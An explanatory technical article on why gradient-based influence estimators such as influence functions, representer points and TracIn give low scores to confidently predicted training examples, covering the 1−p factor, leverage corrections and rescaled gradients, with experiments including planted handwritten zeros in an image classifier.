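# Why gradient-based influence methods underestimate training examples the model predicts confidently

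## What influence means and how gradients are used to estimate it

Influence estimation, also known as training data attribution, tries to measure how much each training example shaped a finished model's behavior. Most practical methods use gradients. When the model has learned a training example well, these methods can give it a score near zero even if it matters greatly to a prediction.

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) built a case where this is easy to see. They added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, then trained a network to tell the two classes apart. A network trained on the photographs alone misclassifies handwritten digits 47.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. The network trained with the 150 zeros classified every zero in the test set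 as an airplane, so those images clearly caused the predictions. Yet none of the four standard estimators consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential training examples. Influence functions, one of the four, ranked frog photographs highest.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

A training example is an input paired with the label the model should learn for it, such as an image and the word "airplane". A classifier uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, to turn an input into a probability for each label. Let p_i be the probability the model gives to the label of training example i. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. In classification it is usually −log p_i, which is 0.69 at p_i = 0.5 and 0.01 at p_i = 0.99. A training example is confidently predicted when p_i is near 1, which means its loss is near 0.

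The model computes a raw score, then converts it to a probability. With two labels, this score amounts to the logit for the correct label, f = log(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, 4.6 at p = 0.99 and 6.9 at p = 0.999. Loss and logit are on very different scales, so raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss by less than 0.01 but adds 2.3 to the logit.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes this list for a few examples at a time and moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, with the step size set by the learning rate. The gradient can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. Its direction gives the proportions in which the parameters should change, and its length gives how steeply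 the loss responds.

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss with respect to the parameters, so it describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Near a minimum the loss is shaped like a bowl, and H describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. The inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move before the slope stops them, which is large in shallow directions and very small in steep ones.

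### What counts as influence

Loosely, the influence of a training example or group of examples is how much its presence changes a model output. Measuring that change requires a comparison, and researchers have chosen different ones.

The oldest is the leave-one-out effect. Train a model on everything, train another without example i, and subtract:

leave-one-out effect = (test loss without example i) − (test loss with all examples)

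A positive value means that the training example helped. "Test" here means only the example whose prediction is being explained. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), traces the idea of influence to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work on regression.

The group effect compares the full model with one trained without a whole set of examples. In *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, a group might be all the images of one class or in one artistic style. The group effect does not necessarily equal the sum of the leave-one-out effects. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that it is usually larger than the sum for examples that belong together.

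*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measures influence within a single training run, without removing any examples. It credits each example with how much the test loss fell or rose when that example updated the parameters. If every step uses a single example, the credits add up exactly to the total fall in test loss over training.

These quantities can differ when a test prediction depends on an unusual image that appears twice in the training set. If one copy is removed, the model still learns the same thing from the other, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of about zero. If both are removed, the prediction may fail. Credit assigned during training goes to both copies, though often very unevenly, because it depends on when each one came up. Garima and colleagues use near-duplicates to argue against defining influence as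 the leave-one-out effect, but that definition still suits someone who wants to know what happens if a single record disappears. The example does show that a score near zero can be right for the leave-one-out effect and far too low for the group effect. A claim that a method underestimates an example should therefore specify which examples are removed.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines influence relative to three choices: the model behavior under study, the intervention on the training example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a different model. Li and colleagues varied these one at a time in a regularized logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, a model simple enough to compute each quantity accurately. Replacing the test example's loss with its logit significantly changed the ranking of training examples, as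 did giving a training example more weight instead of removing it. The ranking after one gradient step had almost no correlation with the ranking that the inverse Hessian gives for full re-optimization. Li and colleagues call such differences specification mismatch, as distinct from approximation error, which is a method's failure to accurately estimate the quantity it targets. Specification mismatch may explain much of the apparent disagreement between influence methods.

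### Why retraining is too expensive

In principle, leave-one-out effects can be measured directly, since n+1 training runs give all of them for a training set of n examples. But two runs on the same data with different random starting points often differ by more than removing one example would change, so each comparison needs many repetitions. Halving the error takes about four times as many models. To measure the effects of just 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a small language model by current standards, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random seeds with 51 models each, or 2,550 training runs. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes one retraining per training example as infeasible for large language models.

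Testing a group of training examples takes less compute than testing a single example, but influential groups are harder to find. If someone already suspects a particular set, a handful of training runs without it will show whether it matters. Otherwise, there are too many candidate sets to test, because 10,000 examples contain almost 50 million pairs and far more sets of 150.

### Three families of estimator

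Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a technique from robust statistics and applied it to modern models. Instead of deleting example i, they change its weight in the training loss by a small amount ε and ask where the minimum moves. At the minimum the gradients of all the training examples cancel. The extra weight adds a push of ε g_i, where g_i is the gradient of example i's loss, and the parameters slide by some shift δ until the walls of the bowl push back equally hard. That balance is Hδ + ε g_i = 0, which gives δ = −ε H⁻¹ g_i. Deleting the example means ε = −1, so the estimated shift is H⁻¹ g_i. Its dot product with g_test, the gradient of the test example's loss, estimates the leave-one-out effect:

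influence function score = g_test · H⁻¹ g_i

(Koh and Liang define H from the average loss rather than the total, so their version has an extra factor of 1/n, but the result is the same.) The formula takes the final parameters, the two gradients and the curvature as inputs and gives the predicted rise in test loss from removing the example.

The Hessian requires the most computation and memory because it has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that even storing such a matrix is infeasible for models with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by approximating the product H⁻¹ g_test directly, once per test example. Each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product.

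The derivation assumes that the training loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and that the model sits exactly there. Logistic regression comes close to meeting these assumptions, but neural networks do not. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues compared the scores with actual leave-one-out retraining and found a correlation of 0.999 for logistic regression but 0.032 for a small neural network. In that same network, the scores had a correlation of 0.974 with roughly the effect of removing an example while holding the model's predictions close to what they were. So for neural networks, an influence function score is an unreliable estimate of the effect of retraining, even before considering the model's confidence. The formula also ignores how removing an example changes the shape of the bowl, and the importance of that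 change depends on the example's leverage.

Representer points come from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, and involve no Hessian. The method treats everything below the network's last layer as a fixed machine that turns an input into a list of features, φ. Suppose that training penalizes large last-layer weights with strength λ, and has reached a point where the gradient for those weights is zero. There the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the training examples. Rearranging the balance expresses the weights as a weighted sum of training features, and the test example's raw score then splits into one term per training example:

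test score = Σ_i α_i (φ_i · φ_test), where α_i = −(1/(2λn)) × (loss derivative of example i)

The loss derivative measures how fast the loss changes as the model's output changes (for logistic loss its size is 1−p_i). Each term in the sum is one training example's contribution to the score, not to the loss. Yeh and colleagues refitted the last layer of an image network under these conditions, rebuilt its outputs from the sum, and got a correlation of almost 1 with the original outputs. Even an exact split doesn't give the effect of removing an example, because retraining without that example can change the α of every other example.

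TracIn is the practical form of the credit that Garima and colleagues assign during training. At step t, an update on example i moves the parameters by −η_t g_i, where η_t is the learning rate. For a small step, the test loss then falls by about η_t g_i · g_test. Adding this up over the steps gives

TracIn score = Σ_t η_t g_i(t) · g_test(t), over the steps t that used example i

with each term divided by the batch size when a step uses several examples at once. On handwritten digits, the predicted change per step had a correlation of 0.978 with the true change in test loss, so the small-step approximation itself seems sound. Replaying every step of a long training run is impractical, however. TracInCP therefore uses the same sum over a few saved checkpoints, meaning copies of the parameters from different moments of training, and evaluates every training example at each of them:

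TracInCP score = Σ_k η_k g_i(k) · g_test(k), over the saved checkpoints k

This ignores the order in which the examples arrived, with the useful side effect that identical copies now get identical scores. Neither version needs a Hessian or a model that has finished training.

Influence functions and representer points are static methods, since they use only the final parameters. TracIn and TracInCP are dynamic methods, which use parameters from throughout training. This distinction does not correspond neatly to the definitions of influence. HyDRA, a dynamic method that Hammoudeh and Lowd cover in their survey, is designed to estimate the leave-one-out effect by tracking a small change in a training example's weight through training. TracIn has a different target, but the formula for HyDRA's fast version, without the penalty on large model weights, differs from TracIn's only in using the final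 test gradient at every step.

### Length and direction

In representer points the loss derivative of the training example stands in the open, inside α_i. In the other formulas it sits inside g_i. The loss depends on the parameters only through the model's output, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

g_i = (derivative of the output with respect to the parameters) × (loss derivative of example i)

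Li and colleagues put the whole family into one form: a signal from the test example, times a term for how the two examples interact through the model, times a signal from the training example's loss. When that last signal is close to zero the product is too, however well the two examples match. (A plain comparison of features leaves out both signals, so it escapes the problem, but it also ignores the labels.)

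The geometry of the dot product makes the same point. For any two arrows a and b,

a · b = (length of a) × (length of b) × (cosine of the angle between them)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A dot product can therefore be large because the directions agree or because one vector is very long. If a test gradient has length 1, a training example whose gradient points exactly the same way but has length 0.01 scores 0.01. One whose gradient has length 10 but a cosine of only 0.05 with the test gradient scores 0.5, fifty times as much. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that gradient lengths within one training set can differ by several orders of magnitude, so such gaps are realistic. For influence functions the second vector is H⁻¹ g_i rather than g_i, but it also shrinks in proportion to the loss derivative.

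An example with a long gradient does move the parameters more at that moment, as Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge. But they object that the approximations let length outweigh almost everything else, so mislabelled and odd examples look influential for every prediction. Garima and colleagues had the same problem when they used TracInCP to explain a classifier of Wikipedia articles. Misclassified training articles kept appearing as strong influences on quite different test articles, and they filtered them out by hand to find a clearer pattern. Filtering removes the examples with the longest gradients from the top of the list but doesn't change the scores of well-learned examples. Renormalization, the remedy that Hammoudeh and Lowd propose, raises those scores by comparing only the gradients' directions.

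## How confidence shrinks a training example's gradient

The standard classification loss has a simple derivative, which gives the exact rate at which a training example's gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the example's label.

### The factor 1−p

Take one training example, and let p be the probability the model gives to its label. The loss −log p depends on p. In turn, p depends on the logit f = log(p/(1−p)), and f depends on the parameters. The chain rule multiplies the three rates of change:

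gradient of the loss = (derivative of −log p with respect to p) × (derivative of p with respect to f) × (gradient of f)

The first factor is −1/p. For the second, solving the definition of f for p gives p = 1/(1+e^(−f)), and the derivative of that function is p(1−p). The two p's cancel, which leaves

gradient of the loss = −(1−p) × gradient of the logit

The gradient of the logit is the direction to move the parameters to make the model more confident in the label. The minus sign is there because a higher logit means a lower loss. The factor 1−p is the probability the model still gives to wrong labels, so it approaches zero as the model learns the example. Once the model is fairly confident, every 2.3 added to the logit divides 1−p by about ten.

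The logit gradient differs between examples and changes during training, but its formula has no factor that shrinks it towards zero as p approaches 1.

| Probability p | Logit f | Loss −log p | 1−p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.00010 | 0.0001 |

In the lower two rows, the loss and 1−p are almost equal, because −log p is close to 1−p when p is close to 1. So if two well-learned examples have logit gradients of the same length, the one with a tenth of the loss has a gradient about a tenth as long.

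The factor 1−p is 4,000 times smaller at p = 0.9999 than at p = 0.6. Suppose two training examples have these probabilities and equally long logit gradients, and an estimator scores each example by the dot product of its loss gradient with a test gradient. To rank higher, the confidently predicted example needs a cosine with the test gradient more than 4,000 times as large as the other's. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the confidently predicted example ranks lower whenever the other's cosine is above 0.00025, even if its own gradient points in exactly the same direction as the test gradient.

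A cosine of 0.00025 corresponds to an angle of 89.99 degrees. In a model with a million parameters, two random directions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.001, and it is positive half the time. An example unrelated to the test prediction could therefore rank higher by chance.

The test example brings in the same factor, since its gradient is also a loss gradient:

g_i · g_test = (1−p_i) × (1−p_test) × (logit gradient of i · logit gradient of test)

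The training factor, 1−p_i, differs between training examples but is the same for every test prediction. A training example with a tiny 1−p_i therefore gets a low score for every test prediction, including the few it may have determined. The test factor is the same for every training example, so at a single set of parameters it scales the scores without changing their ranking. It does affect the ranking when scores are summed over checkpoints, because checkpoints where the model already predicts the test example confidently contribute very little.

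### The low-loss penalty as a theorem

Hammoudeh and Lowd call this lowering of scores the low-loss penalty. They also prove that it isn't peculiar to the logistic loss. Their Theorem 4.1 applies to a model with one output, a, and a loss ℓ(a) that meets these conditions:

- It is twice differentiable.
- It is strictly convex, which means that its slope keeps increasing as a increases.
- It is either decreasing everywhere or even, meaning that ℓ(a) = ℓ(−a).

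Under these conditions, for any two outputs a and a′,

if ℓ(a) < ℓ(a′), then |ℓ′(a)| < |ℓ′(a′)|

where ℓ′ is the loss derivative. Ranking training examples by their loss and ranking them by the size of their loss derivative therefore give the same order.

The first case is a decreasing loss. If a has the lower loss, it must be the larger of the two outputs, so strict convexity makes the slope at a greater than the slope at a′. A decreasing function never has a positive slope, so the greater slope is the smaller in magnitude.

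An even loss has its lowest point at zero, where its slope is zero, and it decreases everywhere to the left of zero. Changing the sign of an output changes neither the loss nor the size of the slope. We can therefore replace any positive output with its negative and apply the argument for decreasing losses to both outputs.

The logistic loss is the decreasing case, where a is the raw score in favor of the correct label. Squared error is the even case, where a is the gap between the model's prediction and the true value. Its slope is 2a, so a gap of 0.1 gives a derivative of 0.2 and a gap of 10 gives a derivative of 20. Absolute error fails the strict convexity condition. Its slope has size 1 at every gap except zero, so small and large errors produce equally large derivatives and there is no low-loss penalty.

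The theorem orders only loss derivatives, while influence scores use whole gradients. The other factor in a gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters, also varies between examples. For the last layer of a network, this factor is the feature vector φ, so an image with a feature vector twice as long has a gradient twice as long at the same p. That difference can reverse the order of two examples at p = 0.98 and p = 0.985, where the values of 1−p are 0.02 and 0.015, but it cannot plausibly make up for a factor of 4,000.

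### More than two labels

With more than two labels, the model produces a raw score for each one. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum. The loss derivative is then a list of numbers, one per raw score. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, derived this list and its length while studying a form of training for language models. In size, the entry for the correct label is 1−p, and the entry for each wrong label is the probability the model gives to that label. By Pythagoras,

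length of the output gradient = √((1−p)² + sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong labels)

The probabilities of the wrong labels add up to 1−p, but the sum of their squares depends on how the model divides that total among them. Yang and colleagues show that with N labels the length is smallest, at √(N/(N−1)) × (1−p), when the wrong labels share the total equally. It is largest, at √2 × (1−p), when a single wrong label has all of it.

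This is enough to break the ordering that Theorem 4.1 guarantees for one output. Consider two training examples in a task with ten labels:

| | Probability of the correct label | Remaining probability | Loss | Length of the output gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.5 | 0.5 on one wrong label | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Second example | 0.45 | 0.55 spread evenly over nine | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The second example has the higher loss but the shorter output gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that such cases exist but expect the theorem to hold for most comparisons with several labels.

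The exception makes little practical difference. The upper bound is at most √2 (about 1.41) times the lower bound, so the order can fail only for two examples whose values of 1−p are within that factor of each other. Examples at p = 0.6 and p = 0.9999, for instance, are always in the expected order.

The chain-rule identity still holds exactly with any number of labels, as long as f is log(p/(1−p)). How the probability is spread across the wrong labels then affects the length of the logit gradient.

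### One factor per token in a language model

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. As *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) sets out, pre-training generally aims to maximize the log-probability of each actual token given the text before it. A training passage is therefore a long series of classification problems, in which the possible labels are all the tokens in the vocabulary. If the loss of the passage is the sum over its tokens, so is its gradient:

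g = −Σ_t (1−p_t) × (gradient of f_t)

Here p_t is the probability the model gives to the token at position t, and f_t is the corresponding logit.

The low-loss penalty also applies to individual tokens within a passage. If the model gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token passage a probability of 0.999 and the other ten a probability of 0.1, the factors 1−p_t add up to 0.99 for the 990 tokens and 9 for the ten. If the logit gradients are similar in length, those ten tokens, one percent of the passage, supply about nine tenths of the total weight.

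This affects attempts to trace where a model learned something. Suppose a news article names Paris as the capital of France and, a few words later, mentions a rare surname. A trained model predicts "Paris" with near certainty but gives the surname a very low probability, so the article's gradient mostly reflects the surname. When the test example is a question about the capital of France, the article may get a low score even if the model learned the answer from many articles like it.

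Scoring tokens separately makes the problem visible but doesn't remove it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes how to split a training sequence into one prediction problem per token and attribute influence to each. It also distinguishes each token's two roles, as the target of one prediction and as part of the input for later ones. The factor 1−p_t shrinks a token's contribution as a target, but the token can still contribute as input by changing the gradients for later tokens that the model predicts less confidently.

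So far this section has covered only the gradient at the model's output, which must pass back through the network's layers to reach the parameters. Yang and colleagues extended their bounds to the activations inside the network, assuming that each layer can scale the gradient only within fixed limits. The bounds stay proportional to 1−p, but the limits multiply across layers, so in a deep network the lower and upper bounds may be too far apart to constrain the gradient much.

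Yang and colleagues measured gradients in a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, during reinforcement learning on logic puzzles. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and a reward determines how strongly and in which direction each answer's tokens change the parameters. They sorted tokens into four groups by probability and found that, across the groups, the length of the gradient over all parameters was roughly proportional to 1−p, where p is the token's probability. Pre-training doesn't use these rewards, but the same factor arises there because both methods use the gradient of a log-probability.

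Yang and colleagues then updated the model using only the tokens with a probability below 0.25. The resulting changes in token probabilities closely resembled those from a full update, whereas an update using only the tokens above 0.75 had a clearly different effect. The high-probability tokens changed more when the update used only low-probability tokens than when it used only high-probability ones. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the high-probability tokens that should have become more likely did so, because the larger gradients of other tokens outweighed theirs.

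Yang and colleagues argue that the gradients of high-probability tokens still matter for performance. Combining two methods that reduce the dominance of low-probability tokens improved a smaller model's results on the puzzles by 46.2%. This improvement is evidence about how to train a model, but it doesn't show which training data a finished model depends on.

### Handwritten zeros among frogs and airplanes

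Hammoudeh and Lowd designed their experiment with handwritten zeros to test whether influence estimators can find training examples that are both decisive and easy to learn. The 10,000 photographs are the frog and airplane training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color pictures in ten classes. The 150 zeros are a random sample from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Labelling them "airplane" imitates a crude attack in which someone plants training data to control how a model treats a certain kind of input.

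CIFAR-10 has 45 possible pairs of classes, and networks trained on some pairs strongly tend to put handwritten digits in one of the two classes. Frogs and airplanes were chosen because they came closest to an even split, so the photographs have little overall effect on how a network classifies a zero.

Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 copies of ResNet9, a small image network, from different random starting points. They trained each copy for ten passes through the data and saved five checkpoints per pass. For each network, they picked a random test zero and used every estimator to rank the training images by their influence on the loss for the predicted label, "airplane". A good estimator should rank the 150 zeros highest.

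The training losses show why this was hard for methods that depend on gradient length. Hammoudeh and Lowd recorded the median loss of the zeros and of the photographs at every checkpoint, and the zeros' loss was generally lower by several orders of magnitude. It also varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third pass alone. When a network is confident, a change of only about 16 in the logit is enough to change the loss by that much.

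They also tracked the gradient norm ratio, which is the median gradient length of the zeros divided by that of the photographs. The ratio closely followed the losses, as expected from the factor 1−p. For instance, if the photographs had a median loss of 0.01 and the zeros 0.00001, the formula would give a ratio of about 1 to 1,000.

The zeros are easy to classify because a pale ring on a black background looks like neither a frog nor an airplane. A network needs only one simple feature to recognize it, and all 150 zeros have the same label, so they also make one another easier to predict. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose digits over another class of photographs for this reason, and they describe the task as unrealistically easy.

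To grade a ranking, they used the area under the precision-recall curve. Going down the ranking from the top, precision is the share of the images so far that are zeros, and recall is the share of all 150 zeros that have already appeared. The area under the curve of one against the other is 1 when every zero comes before every photograph. A random ranking would get about 0.015, which is the zeros' share of the training set. These are the averages over the 30 networks, with the spread between networks:

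| Estimator | Original gradients | Gradients of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Representer points | 0.030 ± 0.009 | 0.778 ± 0.144 |
| Influence functions | 0.029 ± 0.018 | 0.215 ± 0.191 |
| TracIn | 0.140 ± 0.098 | 0.617 ± 0.115 |
| TracInCP | 0.309 ± 0.260 | 0.977 ± 0.001 |

With their original gradients, the two static methods did only about twice as well as chance. The dynamic methods did better because they also use gradients from before the network had learned the zeros, but even TracInCP missed most of the zeros in many networks. Its results also varied widely between networks.

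Rescaling every gradient to length 1 improved all four estimators, and each then consistently ranked zeros in all of its top five places. GAS, the rescaled form of TracInCP, performed best, scoring a near-perfect 0.977 in almost every network.

Representer points improved the most, about 25-fold, and their result is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the loss derivative. For the other three estimators, rescaling removes the whole length of the gradient, including the part that comes from the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters. For representer points, it replaces the loss derivative with its sign and leaves the features unchanged, so the rise from 0.030 to 0.778 comes from the loss derivative alone. The training zeros already resembled the test zero in the network's features, but multiplying by a tiny loss derivative obscured that similarity.

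Influence functions improved much less, to 0.215, so they must have other problems in this network. One possible problem is the inverse Hessian, which is hard to estimate for neural networks.

A gradient is short when the model fits the example well, so the same unusual image can have a short gradient in a classifier and a long one in an image generator. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports results for a generator trained on a similar mixture, with airplanes from CIFAR-10 and 200 MNIST digits. An adaptation of TracIn gave most of the digits high self-influence, which is an example's influence on itself. Methods like TracIn compute self-influence by adding up the squared lengths of an example's own gradients, so the digits apparently had long gradients in this model. A generator has to reproduce the whole image, and one simple feature is not enough for that. When the test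 image was a zero, the method mostly found training zeros, along with a few airplanes centered on black backgrounds.

Planted data in more realistic attacks can also have unremarkable gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd examined a speech recognition system trained on data that included an attack. About 1% of the training recordings began with a short burst of white noise and had a false label, so that the noise would make the system misidentify a digit. Some ordinary recordings had longer gradients than any of the planted ones, and overall gradient length was a poor guide to which recordings were planted.

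The experiment with the zeros shows a group effect, because the two training sets differ by all 150 zeros. It doesn't show the leave-one-out effect of any one zero. That effect is probably negligible, as it is for an image that appears twice in the training set, because the other 149 zeros contain the same simple feature.

A near-zero influence function score for one of the zeros may therefore be accurate, so the table is weaker evidence against the score than it appears. It would still be a mistake to read the ranking as a list of the images responsible for the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd also refer to the group when they conclude that a training example's low loss does not imply that "it and related instances are uninfluential". Testing whether confidence also distorts the estimated leave-one-out effect requires a training example that the model predicts confidently and that has no near-copies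 to take its place.

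## A single memorized example and the missing leverage correction

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.998 to the label of each of two training images. One is an ordinary photograph of an airplane among thousands like it, so a model trained without it would be about as confident. The other is an automobile that someone mislabelled as a truck. No other image supports that label, so a model trained without this image would probably call it an automobile.

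Both images have a loss near 0, and if their logit gradients are similar in length, their loss gradients are equally short. A leave-one-out score near zero is correct for the airplane but wrong for the automobile, at least when the output is the model's prediction for that image or a very similar one. The images differ in their leverage, a quantity from classical statistics that the influence function leaves out.

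### Leverage in linear regression

In linear regression, the leverage h_i is how much the fitted value for example i rises when its target rises by 1 and everything else stays the same. The target has no effect on the fitted value when h_i = 0, and the fitted value always equals the target when h_i = 1, which means the model has memorized it.

Suppose a training example has a target of 10 and a leverage of 0.9, and a model trained on the other examples would predict 0 for it. With the example included, the fitted value is 9, which leaves a residual (the target minus the fitted value) of 1. Removing the example would lower the prediction by 9. The influence function estimates this change as the leverage times the residual, which is 0.9, a tenth of the true effect.

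The residual is small because training on the example has already moved the model's prediction most of the way to the target. Training leaves a fraction 1−h_i of the original gap, so dividing the estimate by 1−h_i restores the full effect, which here is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, trace this formula to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book. They also prove that for squared error and logistic loss, the influence function equals the prediction's sensitivity to the training target multiplied by the residual. This holds for any model at a point where the training gradient is zero and the Hessian has an inverse. An example's influence function score therefore shrinks towards zero as the model fits the example more closely, even if the prediction still depends strongly on the example's target.

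### The Newton step for logistic regression

For logistic regression, let x_i be the feature vector of example i, with its sign reversed if the label is the negative one. The logit for the correct label is then the dot product of the parameters with x_i, and the gradient of the loss is g_i = −(1−p_i) x_i. Differentiating once more gives the example's contribution to the Hessian:

H_i = p_i(1−p_i) x_i x_iᵀ

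This matrix adds curvature only along the direction x_i.

Removing example i leaves a gradient of −g_i, so the parameters shift by some δ to a new minimum. The influence function finds δ using the curvature of the full training loss, H. A Newton step uses the curvature of the loss that remains after the removal:

(H − H_i) δ = g_i

Moving the H_i term to the right-hand side gives

H δ = g_i + p_i(1−p_i) (x_i · δ) x_i

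Both terms on the right are multiples of x_i, so δ is a multiple of H⁻¹x_i. It therefore has the same direction as the influence function's shift and differs only in length. Solving for the length gives

δ = H⁻¹ g_i / (1−h_i), where h_i = p_i(1−p_i) (x_i · H⁻¹ x_i)

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, attribute this estimate to Pregibon's 1981 work on logistic regression. They apply it to the logit of a test example with features x_test:

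fall in test logit ≈ (1−p_i) (x_test · H⁻¹ x_i) / (1−h_i)

Here the leverage h_i is the share of the loss curvature in example i's direction that comes from the example itself. It lies between 0 and 1, so dividing by 1−h_i never makes the estimate smaller. The leverages add up to at most the number of parameters. With 20 parameters and 10,000 examples, they average at most 0.002, and the correction is negligible for most examples. With as many parameters as examples, the average can be far higher.

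The formula also gives the airplane and the automobile different leverage. A confidently predicted example adds little curvature because p_i(1−p_i) is close to zero, but its leverage depends on its share of the total curvature along its features. The airplane's share is tiny because many other images add curvature along the same features. The mislabelled automobile adds just as little curvature, but its share can be close to 1 if almost nothing else adds curvature along the features that make it unusual.

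### An isolated example, worked through

A simple case of logistic regression, with a penalty of (λ/2) times the squared length of the parameter vector, shows how large the error can become. One training example has a feature vector of length 1 that is orthogonal to every other example's, so no other example affects its logit, m.

The example's gradient pushes the logit m up with strength 1−p, and the penalty pulls it down with strength λm. Training stops where the two are equal, at 1−p = λm. If λ is about 0.0004, this happens at m = 6, where p = 0.9975. Without the example, only the penalty acts on this direction, so the logit falls to 0 and the probability to 0.5. The true leave-one-out effect on the logit is therefore 6.

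The curvature along the example's direction is p(1−p) + λ, so the influence function gives

(1−p) / (p(1−p) + λ) = m / (1 + pm)

which is 0.86 for m = 6. The leverage is pm/(1+pm), also about 0.86, so 1−h is 1/(1+pm). Dividing by it gives exactly m. The Newton step is exact here because the only remaining loss in this direction is the penalty, which is a perfect parabola.

| Logit m (the true effect) | 1−p | Leverage | Influence function | Newton step |
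|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20 |

The weaker the penalty, the more confident the model becomes and the larger the true effect, but the influence function never reaches 1.

Even so, the inverse Hessian largely offsets the small gradient. At m = 6, it multiplies the loss derivative of 0.0025 by nearly 350. TracInCP has no such factor, so the final checkpoint contributes only 0.0025 times the learning rate. Representer points give exactly 6, because only the example itself contributes to its logit and the formula divides its small loss derivative by a penalty that is also small.

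If the output is the loss instead of the logit, the leverage correction fixes only part of the error. Removing the example raises its loss from 0.0025 to 0.69. The influence function estimates a rise of 0.0021, and dividing by 1−h increases this only to 0.015. The estimate remains too small because the removed example is also the test example, and its test gradient still contains the factor 1−p. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Newfluence*, avoid the test gradient by computing the loss directly at the shifted parameters, which here gives the correct rise of 0.69.

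### How far influence functions fall short on real data

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared influence function estimates with the results of retraining logistic regression models. Their five datasets covered hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and text about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they formed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They formed most groups from examples that were similar or had similar estimated influence, aiming to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible.

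The estimates ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they were consistently too small, except for groups whose removal lowers the test loss. Newton steps came close to the true effects on most of the datasets, so the neglected change in curvature seems to explain most of the shortfall.

These are group effects, but Koh and colleagues also prove that the correction for a single example is 1/(1−h_i). This factor is large when few other examples lie in the same direction. On synthetic data, they made it vary so much between examples that a low score no longer implied a small effect. Their theory therefore allowed much worse rankings than they found on real data, and they left this gap unexplained.

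Koh and colleagues note that influence functions tend to overestimate, rather than underestimate, the effect of adding examples. This makes sense because the formula also omits the curvature that the new examples add.

Zou and colleagues show that the problem persists for single examples in large models. For a convex loss and random Gaussian features, they prove that the influence function score approaches the true leave-one-out effect multiplied by 1−h_i as the numbers of parameters and examples grow in proportion. They warn that a highly influential example can therefore look unimportant.

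They then trained logistic regressions on synthetic data with twice as many features as examples. With a weak penalty, the leverages averaged about 0.69, so a typical score was roughly a third of the true effect. For each test example, they compared the ranking of the training examples with the ranking from retraining. Influence functions had a Kendall correlation of 0.88, so they put about 94% of pairs in the right order. With the leverage correction, the agreement was almost perfect. A much stronger penalty reduced the average leverage to about 0.05, and both methods then ranked the examples perfectly.

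### Rescaled influence functions

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) turns the single-example Newton step into a general attribution method. It estimates the effect of removing a set of examples by computing a separate Newton step for each one and adding the results. A full Newton step would need a new inverse Hessian for every set, but the rescaled version needs only the original inverse, because in logistic regression each single-example Newton step is the ordinary influence function divided by 1−h_i. Since the scores are additive, users can still search for the most influential set of a given size by taking the examples with the highest scores.

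They tested it on five two-class problems:

| Task | Training examples | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Natural or artificial sounds | 1,600 | 512 |
| Cats or dogs | 9,600 | 2,048 |
| Trucks or automobiles | 9,600 | 2,048 |
| Dogs or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| Spam or ordinary email | 4,137 | 3,294 |

The sound and image features came from fixed pretrained networks, and the email features were word counts. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained and retrained only the logistic regression on top. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, choosing some sets at random and others by similarity or estimated influence. They measured the change in test predictions, test loss, and loss on the full training set, including the removed examples.

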